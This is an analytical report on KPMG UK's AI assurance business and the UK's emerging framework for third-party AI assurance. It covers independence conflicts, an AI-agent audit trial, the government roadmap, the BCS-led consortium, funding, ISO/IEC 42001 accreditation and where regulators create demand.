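KPMG warns that some of its services may not be permissible for its audit clients, which protects the independence of the financial audit. The warning does not settle whether KPMG can sell AI advice one year and AI assurance the next to a company it does not audit, and KPMG does not explain on its service pages where it draws the line. The brochure's usual sequence is a readiness review, a period for repairs and then a formal engagement. This can be legitimate if the client makes the repairs itself, but it is much harder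 to defend if KPMG makes them.

Consultancy.uk raised a related concern about the Big Four's partnerships with companies that sell AI. KPMG describes its alliance with Microsoft as "market leading", and a client may well ask KPMG to assure controls around a Microsoft product. The partnership need not distort KPMG's opinion, but the client's customers would want to know about it.

Liability, however, gives KPMG good reason to confine its opinion to governance and controls, because the more it promises, the more a customer can blame it for. This makes the report less useful to anyone who needs to know whether the system works. Firms will probably widen their opinions only when they can define and test a narrow claim, such as a chatbot's error rate on an agreed set of questions.

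KPMG's technical skill is hard to judge from outside. The people it names on its AI assurance page come from its assurance and controls assurance teams, and it does not say how many data scientists work with them. Even a very capable team would be limited by access, because many companies build on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a few developers supply. ICAEW's *FRC publishes landmark guidance on the uses of AI for audit* noted that audit firms building their own tools on such models have limited information about how the models were made and tested, and that independent assurance reports are not yet available. An assessor hired by a client is likely to have the same problem.

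KPMG UK's best-known AI project of 2026 uses AI to carry out audits rather than providing assurance of AI. In a trial called Project Exponential, more than 100 AI agents worked through every phase of an audit of an unnamed FTSE 250 company while staff carried out the conventional audit (Umesh, 2026, *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*). Cath Burnet, the firm's head of audit, said the results matched the normal audit "in most cases" (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*). An auditor had to step in when one agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents, and according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*, KPMG did not use the agents' work to sign off the accounts. The firm plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits. The project suggests that KPMG can build and supervise a complex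 AI system, which should help it to understand other people's, but KPMG assessed the results itself.

The firm's record in financial audit also counts against it. In October 2023 the FRC fined KPMG £21m over its audits of Carillion, a construction and outsourcing company that collapsed in January 2018. The regulator found that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence or been sceptical enough of what Carillion's managers told them. The audits were several years old by then, and a different team runs controls assurance. KPMG's firm-wide system for managing quality also covers assurance work other than audits, according to its *Our quality control and risk management systems* (2026). Still, KPMG had a detailed audit method and long experience when it audited Carillion, and these are the main strengths it brings to AI. They are of little use if auditors do not challenge the client, which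 may be harder when the client is an AI developer who understands the system far better than they do.

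## KPMG, regulators and standards bodies, 2021 to 2026

No existing certificate in AI assurance comes from a body accredited by UKAS, so a company choosing between KPMG and a specialist has little official guidance on whether either is competent. The UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* on 3 September 2025 partly to address this. The roadmap requires nothing of KPMG, but the qualifications and standards that result from it could affect which firms buyers consider credible.

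### Four barriers and three routes

The government identified four barriers to growth, including the uncertain quality of services. A second was skills, because assessors may need to know machine learning, law, AI governance and technical standards, and smaller firms in particular struggled to attract and keep such people. A third was access to information. Clients guard trade secrets, as the CDEI had noted, but they also may not know what an assessor needs and may fear exposing their systems by sharing too much. The fourth was innovation, because highly capable AI requires new testing methods, but outside firms see little of how developers build it and have weak incentives to invest in research.

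The government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. Professionalisation certifies or registers individual auditors. Process certification gives a quality mark to the methods they use. Through accreditation, UKAS confirms that their firms work competently, impartially and consistently. None of these would certify the AI system being audited, such as a recruitment tool checked for bias, which the government left outside the roadmap's scope.

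The government chose professionalisation because it saw the most near-term potential there and thought the market too young for certification or accreditation. Good practice in assessing AI is still developing, so certifying a method could suggest a consensus that does not exist and make the method harder to update. Providers also combine methods differently for each client. Accreditation has similar problems, because services vary too much for general requirements and there are few standards to judge firms against.

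Much of this reasoning also counts against professionalisation, since an examiner cannot test people on methods the field has not agreed on. The government thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body straight away. But professionalisation can proceed in stages, because experts can write a code of ethics and a list of necessary skills before anyone agrees how to measure bias. The government planned to start with these and leave certification for later, perhaps beginning with AI auditing, which it considered relatively mature. It pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, which has written a common standard of competence for people in cyber security.

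### Effects on large and small firms

The government warned that process certification can shut out smaller firms, but did not otherwise compare how each route affects large and small providers. The table shows the likely differences, based on how the routes work.

| Route | A Big Four firm | A small specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Has many chartered staff and can train people itself, but many of them would need technical skills | Has technical staff who may belong to no profession, and feels fees and study time more |
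| Process certification | Can spread the cost over many clients, but may need several certificates | May be unable to afford the fees or the wait, unless it sells one repeatable test |
| Accreditation | Already has a quality system, but must show that its advisory work does not compromise its impartiality | Must build and document a quality system, but gains a mark that can offset an unfamiliar name |

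Esther Mallowah of ICAEW said the roadmap's focus on the independence, competence and ethics of providers matched the principles in ICAEW's code. A chartered accountant at KPMG would therefore probably find little new in a code for AI assurance.

However, chartered status does not show that someone can test a model. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the roadmap found that technical assessors need deep knowledge of complex AI systems, while governance auditors need more skill in leadership and strategy. A demanding technical exam could therefore favour the start-up.

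The same research found that providers train their own AI auditors because the relevant courses are expensive and of little practical use. In ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), Gareth James, a partner at EY, said EY staff experiment with AI on the firm's own systems and earn internal credentials from bronze to platinum. KPMG UK's training may be different, but any firm of that size can spread the cost of a course over far more people than a start-up. Small firms do benefit from personal qualifications that move with their holders, since a start-up could hire a certified auditor from KPMG but could not acquire KPMG's accreditation that way.

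Process certification would probably be hardest on small firms. The government cited a survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying cyber security products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the cost. A start-up that rewrote its bias test every six months might never hold a certificate for the current version. KPMG would face the same delay but could withstand it more easily.

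Specialists can still win large clients without any of these credentials. In ICAEW's *How assurance helps to support AI adoption* (2025), executives from Unilever and MindBridge, which supplies AI to auditors, described using the specialist Holistic AI to assess their systems. But even a voluntary credential could become a barrier to entry if buyers began to insist on it.

### The consortium

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to lay the foundations of the profession. BCS leads the consortium, which has an initial term of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Emma McGuigan chairs it, and Sharron Gunn, the chief executive of BCS, is vice-chair.

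The founding members listed in BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* do not include KPMG, any other accounting firm or ICAEW, although Gunn is a chartered accountant. The members are BCS, UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, along with two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall.

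The consortium also has observers and an industry advisory group led by techUK. BCS does not name the observers or the group's members, so KPMG could be among them. techUK said the group would connect the consortium with companies that build assurance tools or use AI on a large scale. KPMG does both, so it would be an obvious candidate for the group.

The consortium's first-year work has five parts:

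- a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires, including routes in from fields such as cyber security, data science and internal audit
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering the people who follow it
- a map of the information that assessors need for each type of work
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules
- recommendations on how AI assurance could become a recognised profession

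This goes further on registration than the roadmap, which put the code in the first year and certification or registration later. BCS had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and said in September 2025 that the roadmap reflected its members' long-standing recommendations. BCS has an interest in the outcome because it could end up running the register.

By September 2026, work was under way on the code, the skills framework and the map of information needs, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The sector still had no agreed framework of competence and no professional body to uphold standards.

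### The innovation fund and the change of government

The roadmap also promised an £11m AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to assess highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. It is unclear how much of this remains for applicants. DSIT's contract notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) shows that in January the department awarded NPL £10.5m before VAT, without competition, to run a new centre from April 2026 to March 2030. The centre will develop ways to test AI systems and help companies validate their assurance products.

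NPL called the centre a cornerstone of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* described it as part of the £11m. If the fund pays for the whole contract, only £500,000 is left for everyone else, and with VAT the contract costs more than the fund contains. Yet OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active in July, and techUK planned to discuss the fund's priorities at a September event "as it opens for applications". Unless the government has added money, specialists seeking grants have far less than £11m to compete for, though the centre may help them more than it helps KPMG.

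Keir Starmer's government published the roadmap and launched the consortium. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moves AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, but does not say who takes over AI assurance.

The programme nevertheless appears to be continuing. The consortium was still working two months after the change, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched it, kept the AI brief. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) mentioned gaining a seat in cabinet and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". A law requiring independent assessment would create much more demand than a voluntary code, but the promise was only general.

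### ISO/IEC 42001 and accreditation

Although the government put professionalisation first, accreditation has also advanced, at least for BSI and the other bodies that certify companies against the AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. According to ICAEW's account, Tim McGarr of BSI told the accountants' first AI assurance conference in May 2025 that ISO/IEC 42001 was the most widely used AI standard and took a similar approach to ISO 27001, its counterpart in cyber security.

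UKAS has been running a pilot to accredit these certifiers. In an update issued after the roadmap, it said the first seven, including BSI's certification business and Alcumus ISOQAR, were close to completing the process. Its assessors were observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

KPMG UK could obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its own use of AI, advise companies that want one, or become a certifier. It is unclear whether the firm holds a certificate, and one awarded to another KPMG member firm would not automatically cover KPMG UK. A certificate would show that KPMG manages its own AI properly, which is a different skill from assessing a client's AI.

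Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, proposed a larger role for accreditation. They want the AI Security Institute to help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS to certify the firms that meet them. They think only domestic firms should assess some of these systems. They also want the institute to develop its free testing software, Inspect, into an industry standard, which would lower the cost of entering the market. KPMG UK's eligibility for the work reserved for domestic firms would depend on whether the government counted a member of a global network as domestic. Cheaper testing tools would mainly help its smaller rivals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit.

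### Where regulators create demand

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the communications regulator Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The DRCF's *AI Assurance* (2025) describes where the four regulators' rules might lead companies to seek assurance. The regulators set no general requirement to buy it, but companies must comply with existing law, and an outside assessment can help them do so and prove it.

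The ICO comes closest to creating compulsory demand. When it audits an organisation, it looks for evidence of external audit or accreditation, and in past investigations it has asked AI developers or their customers to commission an independent audit. Its own voluntary audits of companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools found considerable room for improvement in data protection. The ICO thinks outside assessors could usefully test a model's statistical accuracy, look for discrimination, analyse source code and trace how data moves through a system. This work is technical, so an opinion like KPMG's, which covers governance and controls, would address only part of it.

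The FCA's rules suit KPMG better. Financial firms must manage their risks, maintain proper systems and controls, and deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whether a person or a model decides who gets a loan. A bank might therefore buy an independent opinion on its controls over a credit model. But the FCA lets the bank choose its technology and assurance, and the bank remains responsible for compliance whatever the assessor concludes.

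The Online Safety Act requires online services to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, including how their algorithms might spread it. Ofcom recommends in its guidance that services consider external assessments as part of this work. Ofcom's guidance on network security also refers operators of essential digital services to a framework under which they should understand automated decisions and be able to replicate them.

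The CMA creates demand less directly. It can require companies to hand over data and code, and can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. A shop could be liable if its chatbot misleads customers about prices, even when it bought the chatbot from another company, so it has a reason to have the chatbot tested before using it.

KPMG's *Building confidence in your AI assurance journey* addresses the same worries, listing privacy, regulatory compliance and customers' trust among the reasons for companies to strengthen their governance. According to techUK, investors are also asking for evidence of assurance before they commit money, insurers are taking it into account, and buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts.

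### KPMG UK's public record

There is little public evidence of KPMG UK's role in shaping policy on AI assurance. techUK listed Isabel Simpson, global head of data privacy at KPMG Law, as a speaker at its Digital Ethics Summit in 2023. IESBA, which sets international ethical standards for accountants, included the KPMG UK partner Ian Freeman in its conference programme (IESBA, 2025). According to his programme biography, Freeman has worked with regulators, is involved with ICAEW, and sits on steering committees that guide KPMG's approach to auditing AI. Both listings show that KPMG people have access to these discussions, but not what they argued for.

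Other Big Four firms have been more visible than KPMG at ICAEW. ICAEW's published accounts of the May 2025 conference quote partners from Deloitte and EY but nobody from KPMG, and the booking page for its *AI Assurance Conference 2026* (2026) lists Deloitte as the event's partner. KPMG staff may well have attended, or spoken in sessions that ICAEW did not write up.

KPMG UK has no known response to the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, though it may have sent one without publishing it. It is also unclear whether the firm has given evidence to Parliament on AI assurance, has dealt with the FRC, FCA or ICO over its AI assurance service, or has people on the AI committees of BSI or the international standards body ISO. The one clear link between the consortium and those committees is Smith, who is deputy chair of the UK's national AI standards committee, according to AIQI Consortium's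 *Consortium Chair and Vice-Chair*.

KPMG has no published position to compare with what the government adopted, and the views of accountants in general are only a rough substitute. At an ICAEW round table in 2023, participants said that good AI assurance needed an understanding of the risks, certified skills and clear standards, including standards for the assurance process. Two years later, the government began work on skills and postponed the certification of processes.

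ICAEW had another chance to influence policy in 2026, when it joined DSIT and others in organising a workshop on practical forms of third-party assurance. Ralton wrote in *AI Assurance Forum explores practical approaches to third-party AI assurance* that the organisers hoped to apply lessons from centuries of assurance work in London. Accountants have therefore helped shape the discussion without a seat in the core consortium, though KPMG's own contribution is unknown.

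### Large firms and the writing of the rules

The case for involving large accounting firms is that they know how a regulated profession works. Mark Cankett of Deloitte said at the 2025 conference that finance had spent more than 200 years developing consistent ways to provide assurance. He said much of this could be reused for AI, including rules on quality control, independence and conflicts of interest, though he accepted that AI is a much less settled subject. Still, people writing a code from scratch could easily overlook problems that auditors know well, such as what to do when a paying client disputes a finding.

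One objection is that these firms may favour requirements they already meet. If registration depended on years of supervised audit experience, KPMG's staff would qualify more easily than a start-up's engineers, even if the engineers were better at finding faults in a model. Requiring extensive paperwork for every assessment would also cost a small firm proportionately more. Self-interest would be hard to detect because firms might propose such rules in good faith, and the rules might even improve quality. There is no evidence that KPMG has asked for such rules.

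Keeping accounting firms out of the core group reduces this risk but does not remove commercial interests from the consortium. BSI sells certification, UKAS would have more work if accreditation spread, and BCS could run the new register. The government can hardly exclude everyone with something to gain, because that would rule out many of the people who understand the subject. But it could publish the names of the industry advisers and their comments on drafts, so that a small specialist could see who had asked for a costly requirement.

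The parts of the consortium's work likely to matter most to KPMG are the skills framework and the code of ethics. The framework could let a data scientist with no chartered qualification register by demonstrating ability, which would weaken the accountants' head start. The code could stop people from assessing a system that they or their firm had recently advised on. A rule covering the whole firm would affect KPMG much more than a specialist that sells only assessments.
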